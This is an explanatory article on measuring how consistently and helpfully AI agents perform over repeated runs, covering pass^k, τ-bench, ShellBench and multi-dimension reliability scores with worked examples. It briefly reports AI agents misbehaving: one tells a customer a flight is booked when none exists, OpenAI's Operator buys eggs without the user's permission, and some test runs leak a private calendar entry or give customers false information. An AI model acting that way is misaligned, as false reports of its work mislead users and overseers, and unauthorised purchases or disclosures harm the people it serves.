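# Consistency and helpfulness as measures of an AI agent's reliability over repeated use

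## What consistency and helpfulness mean for an agent used many times

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, it can search a database, edit a file or issue a payment, and it uses the results to choose its next action. An agent in regular use handles the same kinds of request many times, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out that most published scores rest on a single attempt at each task. One successful attempt shows that the agent can do the task, but gives little idea of whether it will succeed the next time or whether the customer will find the result helpful.

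Engineers in older fields define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period, under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain why nobody can yet apply that definition to agents. "Failure" is ambiguous, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions that an agent will meet. Operating conditions also change as the surrounding software, the data and users' habits change. Researchers therefore use narrower properties that they can measure now. Consistency is how similar an agent's repeated attempts are. Helpfulness is how well the agent serves what the user needs, including how much effort it requires from the user.

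### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, and one of its tasks illustrates most of the terms used here. A customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. She prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. To complete the task correctly, the agent must process the return of the bottle, refund $54.04 to her credit card, and also tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

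Mei is a simulated user, played by a second language model. A run is one complete attempt by the agent at this task, and the trajectory is the sequence of actions in that run. For example, the agent might look up the customer, open the order, compare prices, and file the return. (Some authors use "trajectory" more broadly, for the full record of messages and tool responses.) The harness is the software through which the model reads the order and calls the return function. Any test of an agent is a test of the model and the harness together.

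A session is one conversation or piece of work between an agent and a user. In τ-bench, each run is one session, because Mei never comes back. A real customer might write again a week later to ask where the money is, which would start a second session.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes an agent's closing message from the actual outcome. An agent can tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

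### Three kinds of repetition

People who ask whether an agent is "consistent" may have any of three situations in mind.

Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. That agent has poor outcome consistency, meaning that repeated runs of the same task end differently. Trajectory consistency is about whether the agent takes similar steps in each run. Two runs could both end in a correct refund although the agent verified the customer's identity in only one of them, and an auditor would care about that even if the customer did not.

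When the same user returns, the agent often should not behave identically. If Mei asks for a second refund on the bottle, the agent should refuse, because the order's status has changed since her first request. She can fairly expect the agent to keep track of what she has already told it and not contradict its earlier answers. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey of the field by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), classes this ability under memory, separately from consistency.

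Different users can also word the same request differently. One customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan", and both should get the same result. One of the deployment requirements Yao and colleagues list is that an agent behave consistently across different kinds of users with the same request. Inconsistency between customers is riskier for a company than inconsistency in a repeated test. If one customer gets a refund and another in the same position does not, the company risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

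Tests do not always separate these situations. When τ-bench reruns Mei's task, her instructions and the database stay the same, but the simulated user writes her messages anew each time. A failure on the second run may come from variation in the agent or from a change in Mei's wording. Yao and colleagues want this mixture because real conversations vary too, but it makes a rerun in τ-bench a little harder than a strict repeat.

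### Why the same request can end differently

The most familiar cause of inconsistent answers is sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

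A model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes sending one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

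Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's answer depends on a very large number of such sums, and when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

Thinking Machines finds that the order changes from one request to the next mainly because the server's traffic changes. A server groups requests from many users into batches, the size of the batch rises and falls with demand, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common account instead blames the many cores of a graphics chip, which finish their work in an unpredictable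 sequence, but the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. When the routines were rewritten to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. A test job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 seconds on the faster of two deterministic versions.

A difference that is trivial in a paragraph about a physicist can matter for an agent, because an agent builds each step on the ones before it. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for agents to repair, using three models, two harnesses and ten runs of each configuration. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different repair strategies. The same agent's score varied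 by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run a researcher looked at.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce that spread in their tests, and it could hurt performance. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, on the same harness. None of the three models was a frontier model, so the size of the spread may differ for stronger ones. The causes probably still apply, since server load and tool timing affect any hosted model. Providers of many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature at all.

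An agent's average score can also hold steady while the set of tasks it solves changes, because tasks that flip from pass to fail can be offset by tasks that flip the other way. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, included an unplanned control in the form of two configurations that were identical up to the end of the first attempt. Even at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail.

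An agent's behavior can also change over weeks because a provider replaces the model with a new version or a developer edits the harness. Even new hardware or a new software library can alter the model's arithmetic. The agent's tools can change too, such as when a shop's database starts returning dates in another format. Anthropic advises developers to keep a set of tasks that the agent already passes nearly every time and to rerun it continuously, so that they can detect drift from a drop in the pass rate.

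Stored memory adds another difficulty, because an agent that keeps notes on Mei receives different input in March than in January, even if she types the same words. Rabanser and colleagues warn that small inaccuracies in stored memory can compound into quite different behaviour. More runs on one afternoon will average out the noise from sampling and server load, but they will not reveal a bad note in one customer's file.

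### Helpfulness is more than passing the checks

The field took the word "helpful" largely from work on chat assistants. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an AI system should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They called an assistant helpful if it clearly attempts the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, and asks for details when it needs them. Ideally it also redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting a different approach to someone who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level programming language. Askell and colleagues conceded that the criteria are partly subjective.

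Repeated use played little part in this work. The follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), states that the work had focused on average-case behaviour. An assistant that is helpful on average can still fail the same person every third time.

Tests of agents usually check something narrower than helpfulness. In Mei's task, the software passes an agent only if the final database matches the one correct version and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent could ask Mei twenty rounds of needless questions and still pass. Yao and colleagues call a pass "necessary but not sufficient" because the agent might have filed the return without asking her to confirm, against the shop's policy. Anthropic's guide outlines a fuller set of checks for a refund. Code verifies that the agent confirmed the customer's identity,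 processed the refund and stayed within ten turns. A judge model, a language model that grades an agent's work, then assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

Checks can also fail an agent that helped the customer. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem from the successor to τ-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test counted this as a failure, although by Anthropic's account the customer got a better solution than the one in the answer key. The airline may not have been pleased with that solution, so anyone measuring helpfulness has to decide whose interests count.

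### Steady and wrong

In measurement theory, a measure is reliable if it gives the same reading each time, and valid if the reading reflects what one wants to know. A kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much is reliable but not valid. The distinction applies both to agents and to the tests used to evaluate them.

An agent that refuses every refund has perfect outcome consistency on Mei's task, because every run ends the same way, but it is useless to her. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right) while pursuing goals the user did not intend.

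Tests also contain errors that recur in every run. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, and Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Problems remain despite repairs. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single determinate answer, and that the benchmark's way of combining scores overestimates some models. An unsolvable task produces a failure in every run, so the results look the same as those of an agent that consistently cannot do the job. More runs make the measured failure rate more precise but don't correct this error. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task is most likely broken.

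### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a test has ten valid tasks. Agent A always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.7, independently on every run. Both agents have a pass@1 (the share of single runs that succeed) of 70%.

If one task is picked at random and run eight times, A has a 70% chance of succeeding on all eight runs, because that is the chance that the task is one of its seven. B's chance is 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

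| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 70% | 70% |
| All eight runs succeed | 70% | about 6% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | 70% | over 99.9% |

Real agents fall between A and B. On one harness, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and solved 15.5% of the tasks in all five runs. With the same pass@1, an agent like A would have solved 34.4% of the tasks in all five runs, and an agent like B about 0.5%.

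A is easier to manage because its owner can find the three tasks it always fails and send them to a human. But a customer with one of those three problems will never get help from A, however often she tries, whereas B might succeed if she asks again. Asking again only works if she can tell that the first attempt failed, and if the failure did no lasting harm. She loses only a minute if a search finds nothing, but a refund to the wrong card is harder to undo.

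Researchers define a reliable agent in three ways. Some require it to succeed every time, which they measure with pass^k, the chance that all k runs at the same task succeed. Others treat reliability as a set of properties separate from accuracy, with repeatable behaviour alongside robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure and limited harm. A third group calls an agent reliable if users can keep relying on it for help that is worth their effort.

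## First view: a reliable agent succeeds every time

Under the strictest of the three definitions, an agent is reliable at a task only if it completes the task on every run. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this in customer service, where agents "only have one chance to serve the user". They therefore considered it unrealistic to let an agent reflect on a failed attempt and start over.

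Unpredictable errors are also harder for the company that runs the agent to manage. Suppose a shop's agent processes 1,000 refunds a day and gets each one right with probability 0.99. About ten refunds go wrong every day, and a day without an error happens about once every 63 years. The shop doesn't know in advance which refunds will go wrong, so it has to check all 1,000 or wait for customers to complain. If all the errors came from one rare kind of refund, the shop could hand that kind off, as agent A's owner could, and stop checking the rest.

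Pass@1 is 99% in both cases, and the same number of customers get a wrong refund. A shop that can easily undo any error may need no other figure. But pass^100 is about 37% in the first case and 99% in the second, which matters to a shop that wants to know which tasks it can leave unattended.

### Pass@k, the older measure

Pass^k is the counterpart of pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) took pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes short Python functions from a description. The test had 164 hand-written problems. A function counted as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests, which are small programs that run the function and compare its output with the right answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with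 a single attempt at each, and 70.2% at least once in 100 attempts.

The second figure is useful to a programmer who has tests, because they can run them on all 100 attempts and keep one that passes. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best attempt. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, produced at least one correct function for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the attempt that was most probable per token, without the tests, it was correct for only 44.5%. A customer-service agent usually has no oracle to pick its best attempt.

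Tuning an agent for pass@k can make it less consistent. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A developer who cares about pass^k wants less variety, at least on tasks that the agent can already do.

### How to estimate pass^k

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs at a task, and its developer wants to know pass^3. Yao and colleagues estimate it as the fraction of three-run groups in which every run succeeded. If C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(8,3) = 56 such groups, and all three runs succeeded in C(6,3) = 20 of them. The estimate is 20/56, or about 0.357.

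In general, the estimate of pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs is C(c,k)/C(n,k), and a benchmark's pass^k is the average of these estimates over its tasks. Chen and colleagues similarly estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). For the same eight runs, the estimated pass@3 is 1, because only two runs failed and every group of three therefore contains a success.

Cubing the observed success rate is quicker, but the result is too high on average. Here it gives 0.75³ = 0.422. For a simpler example, if an agent succeeds half the time, its true pass^2 is 0.25. When a developer runs it twice, there is a 25% chance that both runs succeed, a 50% chance that only one does, and a 25% chance that both fail. Squaring the observed rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.375. This is above the true value because two successes raise the estimate by more than two failures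 lower it.

The counting method gives 1 if both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25, which is correct. It is also unbiased for larger numbers. If the runs are independent, the chance that any given group of three all succeed is exactly the true pass^3 for that task. Averaging over all 56 groups leaves the expected value unchanged, even though the groups overlap. An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, since with only three runs, the estimate of pass^3 for one task is always either 0 or 1. Using more than k runs gives a steadier estimate. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

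Another error is to estimate pass^k by raising a benchmark's published pass@1 to the power k, which gives too low an answer whenever tasks differ in difficulty. If a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent completes one 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time, pass@1 is 70%, and 0.7² is 49%. The true pass^2 is the average of 0.9² and 0.5², which is 53%. For k = 2, the gap always equals the variance of the tasks' success rates, which here is 0.04. At k = 8 the true value is about 22% and the shortcut gives 6%, because the agent still often completes the easy task eight times in a row but almost never does so with the hard one. Agents A and B in the previous section were the two extremes of this effect.

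### τ-bench

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at the company Sierra, with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and it serves a customer played by GPT-4. The agent may take at most 30 actions. The tools enforce some of the policy and return an error if, for example, the agent tries to charge a card not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules on its own, such as how many free bags a passenger gets with a given membership and cabin class.

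If a task had two defensible endings, an agent could fail by choosing the one the benchmark didn't accept, and its pass^k score would mean little. The researchers therefore rewrote each customer's instructions until they believed that only one final database state was possible. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks with very low success rates. Some errors remained, as the later audit of the airline tasks showed.

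GPT-4o was the best model in the 2024 results, with a pass@1 of 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Yao and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind were not consistent enough for real applications.

The same figures also show that GPT-4o's failures were spread unevenly across tasks. If all the retail tasks had been equally hard for it, a pass@1 of 61% would have given a pass^8 of about 2%. GPT-4o must have completed a sizeable group of tasks nearly every time, while its success on others depended largely on chance.

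The researchers also read 36 failed retail runs to see what had gone wrong. In 55% of them, the agent had filled in a wrong detail or told the customer something false or incomplete. In 25%, it had taken the wrong kind of action. For instance, one customer wanted to exchange two items, and the agent exchanged the first immediately, which used up the order's only allowed exchange. In the remaining 19%, it had done only part of what the customer asked, such as correcting the address on one order when several were wrong.

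*MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents to work with users, describes τ²-bench, the main revision of the benchmark. τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which the customer can also use tools, as when a support agent talks someone through a repair. Repeated runs can then differ in the customer's actions as well as her messages.

Other benchmarks have since adopted pass^k. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, reports pass^3 on Claw-Eval, a test of long tasks with many files. Claude Opus 5 reached 74.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 68.9% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 60.0%. These figures are not comparable with GPT-4o's on τ-bench, because the tasks and k differ. Two open models had almost the same overall score on Claw-Eval, 70.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 70.2 for MiniMax-M3, but their pass^3 was 61.6% and 55.6%.

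### ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday errands rather than customer service. They clustered more than 10 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants, and developers wrote 100 tasks based on common clusters. A typical task comes with nearly 200 files, some of them out of date or contradictory. Twelve models attempted the tasks in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, three times each. One model did not run in one harness, which leaves 53,100 runs. An agent passes a task only if it meets all the task's criteria, usually seven or eight. A judge model applies the criteria for 90 of the tasks, and code checks the other ten.

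Across all models and harnesses, pass@1 was 44.4%, pass@3 was 61.2% and pass^3 was 28.2%. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had the highest average pass@1, at 62.5%. Its pass@3 was 75.1% and its pass^3 was 48.8%.

We can use these three figures to work out how Astra's successes were distributed. A case here is one task in one harness at one effort level, and Astra has 1,500 cases with three runs each. It passed all three runs in 48.8% of cases and none in 24.9% (100% minus pass@3). In the other 26.3%, it passed one or two. The right-hand column below shows what these shares would have been if every case had the same 62.5% chance of success on each run.

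| Result of three runs | GPT-6 Astra | If all cases were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| One or two pass | 26.3% | 70.3% |
| None passes | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Astra therefore resembled the steady agent A more than the erratic agent B. Most of its cases had the same result in all three runs. In the cases with mixed results, it passed about 52% of its runs.

Three runs is a small sample, however, so the table probably makes Astra look steadier than it is. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will still pass three runs in a row about half the time, and the table would list that task under "all three pass". Some of the cases in the top and bottom rows would turn out mixed over ten runs.

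The table also shows that pass^3 alone does not distinguish consistent failures from inconsistent ones. Astra scored 48.8%, and the other 51.2% of cases were split about evenly between these kinds of failure. They need different remedies, as they did with agents A and B, and publishing pass@k next to pass^k separates them.

The leading models also differed more on pass^3 than on pass@1. Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 1.1 percentage points of one another on pass@1 but scored 48.8%, 47.0% and 45.8% on pass^3. A buyer may still prefer Sol, since Koc and colleagues estimate that a run cost $0.19 with Sol and $1.10 with Astra. Among lower-ranked models, Meta's Muse Wonder Full had a slightly higher pass@1 than Claude Opus 5.5 (47.4% against 47.0%) but a lower pass^3 (26.0% against 29.4%). This was partly due to a fault when Muse ran in the Claude Code harness, where 18.9%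 of its runs ended without leaving any files and its pass^3 was only 13.7%.

The harness also affected Astra's results. On the same tasks, its pass^3 ranged from 37.7% in Claude Code to 54.7% in Codex. Its pass@1 was 64.7% in both Codex and a third harness, Hermes, but its pass^3 was 3.4 points lower in Hermes, at 51.3%. That difference is about ten cases out of 300, so it could be chance.

The lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness was one of the five, and several co-authors help maintain it. OpenClaw had the highest pass@1, although the top four harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. These affiliations matter little for comparing pass@1 with pass^3, because both measures use the same runs and grades.

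### Humanity's First Exam

An agent's failures can come from its tools, its harness or a confusing customer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) removes all of these and tests whether models answer very easy questions correctly every time. Its authors work at Google, most of them at Google DeepMind. The benchmark has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones in front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to name the color of the third letter of each word.

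Under the main score, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in all four runs, for a total of sixteen correct answers. This is closer to what a company needs than sixteen repeats of one prompt, because customers rarely use the same words twice.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from several developers. The top five answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient version of the measure. Their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the two measures was much wider for weaker models. Family pass@4 barely distinguished the 12 models in the paper's chart, which all scored at least 98.5%, but the lowest family pass^4 score among them was 18.6%.

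If all prompts were equally hard and errors were independent, a model would need to answer each prompt correctly with probability 0.924^(1/16), or about 99.5%, to score 92.4%. No model in the top five had a pass@1 that high. Under the same assumptions, a model with a pass@1 of 98% would pass only about 72% of the families, less than any of the five achieved. Their errors must therefore have been concentrated in certain families, just as Astra's failures were in certain tasks.

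Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models spend more computation on reasoning before they answered helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. More reasoning is therefore not a general fix for inconsistency, at least when the model has misread the image.

The scores do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the exam is harder than a random sample of easy ones. A starting prompt qualified only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May and June 2026. Selection also favored failures that would look absurd to an ordinary person. Google's announcement of the benchmark, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, states that frontier models have made significant progress on it in six months.

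Google also sells some of the models it tested, and it has published only about a fifth of the prompts, so outsiders cannot check the full ranking. The difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 is safer to rely on than the order of the companies, because it appeared in all 18 models and ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately left out tools and harnesses so the results would reflect the model alone, but an agent makes many decisions in each run. An agent that got each step right 99.5% of the time would complete a twenty-step task about 90% of the time if every step had to be right. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

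### How large should k be?

A fair objection to pass^k is that k is arbitrary. Yao and colleagues report values up to k = 8, Koc and colleagues use 3, and Kelly and colleagues use 4. An imperfect agent's score falls or stays level as k rises, so a developer who wants a higher score can choose a smaller k.

The choice of k can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose one agent always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half. Its pass^k is 50% for every k. A second agent completes each task with probability 0.8 on each attempt. Its pass^3 is 51%, slightly above the first agent's score, but its pass^4 is 41%, well below it.

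The simplest reply is to publish the whole curve of pass^k against k, as Yao and colleagues did. Eight runs per task are enough to estimate pass^k for every k from 1 to 8. Readers can then pick the k that matches their intended use. For example, pass^4 suits a manager who checks an agent's weekly reports once a month.

This works for small numbers, but the argument for pass^k began with a business that repeats a task thousands of times, and no benchmark runs a task that often. A short series of successes is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds only 37% of the time has a 5% chance of passing three runs in a row, and one that succeeds 69% of the time has about the same chance of passing eight. A developer would need 299 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at a task at least 99% of the time. Running each of the 100 tasks 299 times would cost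 about $33,000 for a single harness and effort level, at ShellBench's average cost for Astra.

A low pass^3 is therefore good evidence that an agent is not ready to work unattended, but a high one shows only that it has passed an early test. Companies that need more certainty can do most of their runs on the few tasks where an error would be expensive.

### What counts as success?

Another objection is that a pass^k score depends entirely on the grader's definition of success. One ShellBench task shows how large this effect can be. A user named Zainab wants a restaurant for herself and three friends that evening. An old web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but it has closed for a private party, according to an email sent that afternoon. A Thai restaurant has a free table, but at the wrong branch. One guest cannot eat shellfish and another cannot eat sesame. The right choice is Kesar Kitchen,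 where Zainab has a confirmed booking.

The agents chose Kesar Kitchen in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed. Another 331 failed only because the note to Zainab did not name all the files behind the decision. Koc and colleagues remark that these runs received the same grade as a recommendation for a closed restaurant.

Pass^3 depends heavily on the definition of success. The 531 runs form 177 cases of three. If success means choosing the right restaurant, the nine wrong choices can cause at most nine cases to fail, so pass^3 on this task is at least 94.9%. If it means meeting all nine criteria, the 152 passing runs can produce at most 50 cases with three passes, so pass^3 is at most 28.2%.

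The stricter grading had a basis, because Zainab had asked for the exact files that settled the budget and the timing. But the criterion required the agent to name five separate sources, and mentioning the restaurant, time and party size from the booking did not count as naming the booking confirmation. Many people would have been satisfied with the note as it was.

With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine runs in Codex failed only because of missing sources, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. The agent left out sources quite regularly in Codex, so these failures were not mainly a sign of inconsistency, and a developer might be able to correct them with a clearer instruction.

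Defenders of pass^k can answer that the criteria are at fault, since the formula works with any definition of success. A company can write its own criteria and recompute the score from the same runs. Koc and colleagues did something similar for pass@1. Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when they removed the criteria about naming sources, and to 74.7% when they also removed those about outdated information. With both sets removed, Codex rose from fourth to first among the harnesses, and OpenClaw fell from first to fourth.

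This answer is sound, but it means that "succeeds every time" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the criteria. Looser criteria are not always better for the user. In another ShellBench task, 422 of 531 runs failed to make sure somebody would collect a child from school. An answer that did not mention the pickup also failed, and most parents would probably agree with that grade. Of the 26,151 runs that met every criterion for correct work, 2,589 broke a safety criterion. In a task about a clinic appointment, for example, an agent may use a private calendar entry to find a suitable time, but it fails if it reveals that entry to the clinic.

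## Second view: reliability is separate from accuracy and has several parts

Pass^k treats all failures alike, whether an agent leaves a source out of a note or reveals a private calendar entry. A low score also doesn't show whether an agent is erratic or just bad at the job. Rabanser and colleagues, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, prefer a set of several scores reported alongside accuracy. In *New Paper*, an essay about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that accuracy measures how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns what those failures are like.

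Rabanser and colleagues took the parts of the profile from industries where failures can kill people, and found the same four concerns in all of them. Flight software has to behave deterministically, and a reactor's protection system must respond the same way each time conditions call for a shutdown. Carmakers test how a vehicle copes with a failed sensor or bad weather. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a plant could fail and estimate the probability of each. Aviation authorities set targets according to how bad a failure would be, and aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

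| Dimension | Question | What Rabanser and colleagues measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, actions and use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy with failing tools, new data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Its stated confidence against its results |
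| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Broken rules and their severity |

Each dimension has between two and four scores, for a total of twelve, and all of them run from 0 to 1.

Two incidents suggest why a single measure of reliability is not enough. In 2025 a *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without his permission. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. A repeatability test might have caught the chatbot's problem, but it would not catch an agent that buys eggs without permission every time.

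### Consistency, worked out on five runs

Suppose a shop's agent handles the same return five times. It can look up the customer (C), open the order (O), read the return policy (P) and issue the refund (R). The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Run | Actions | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, O, P, R | Correct refund | 4 cents | 30 s |
| 2 | C, P, O, R | Correct refund | 4 cents | 30 s |
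| 3 | C, O, O, R | Correct refund | 4 cents | 30 s |
| 4 | C, O, P, R | Correct refund | 4 cents | 30 s |
| 5 | C, O, P, O, P, O, P | No refund | 14 cents | 80 s |

**Outcome consistency** for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Here p is 0.8, so the score is 0.6² = 0.36. The score is low for an agent that succeeded four times out of five because it is based on how often two runs end the same way. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.8, two of its runs end the same way with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For an agent that succeeds half the time, that probability is 0.5, the lowest possible. The formula rescales the range from 0.5 to 1 to run from 0 to 1, so 0.68 becomes 0.36.

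**Trajectory consistency** has two scores, one for which actions the agent takes and one for their order. Only successful runs count, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons, according to the *Methodology* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Princeton project that publishes the results. That leaves runs 1 to 4, which form six pairs.

To compare actions regardless of order, one first works out what share of each run went to each action. Run 1 has 25% of each. Run 3 has 25% C, 50% O, no P and 25% R. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such distributions are. It averages them into a midpoint M, which here is 25% C, 37.5% O, 12.5% P and 25% R, and then averages their distances from it:

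JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)]

The sums run over all actions a. The divergence is 0 if the two runs have the same mix of actions and 1 if they have no action in common. For runs 1 and 3, the two sums are 0.104 and 0.208, so the divergence is 0.156. For runs 1 and 2 it is 0, because they contain the same actions in a different order. Of the six pairs, the three that include run 3 have a divergence of 0.156 and the other three have 0. The average is 0.078, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score of 0.92.

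Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, compares the order of two sequences by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Dividing this count by the length of the longer sequence puts it between 0 and 1. Turning run 1 into run 2 takes two substitutions, which gives 2/4 = 0.5, and turning run 1 into run 3 takes one, which gives 0.25. The average over the six pairs is 0.29, so the score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

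**Resource consistency** measures how steady cost, time and similar quantities stay. To calculate it, one divides each quantity's standard deviation by its mean, averages these ratios, and raises e to the power of minus that average. The five costs have a mean of 6 cents and a standard deviation of 4 cents, a ratio of 0.67. The times have a mean of 40 seconds and a standard deviation of 20 seconds, a ratio of 0.5. The average ratio is 0.58, so resource consistency is e^−0.58, or 0.56.

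The overall consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally, after averaging the two trajectory scores. This agent gets 0.58.

The published descriptions disagree on two details that affect the scores in this example. The paper's formula uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while *Methodology* uses its square root, which would lower the score for actions from 0.92 to 0.80. The paper's appendix measures resource consistency only over successful runs, while *Methodology* includes all runs. Excluding the failed fifth run would raise resource consistency from 0.56 to 1. A company that wants to compare its agent with the published scores should run the team's released code rather than work from the formulas.

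### Two properties of the outcome score

Like the agent that refuses every refund, an agent that fails every run of every task gets an outcome consistency of 1, so the score should always be read alongside accuracy. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists results for 15 agents. One with an accuracy of only 16.7% has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

This measure is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. For a given accuracy, the average of (2p − 1)² over a set of tasks is lowest when p, the agent's chance of success, is the same on every task. An agent with 16.7% accuracy therefore cannot score below (2 × 0.167 − 1)², or about 0.44, while an agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1.

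The score is also too high on average when the number of runs is small. Let p be the agent's true chance of success at a task and p̂ the share of K runs that succeeded. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/K, so the expected value of (2p̂ − 1)² is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. The second term is the excess. A coin-flipping agent should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.02 with 50.

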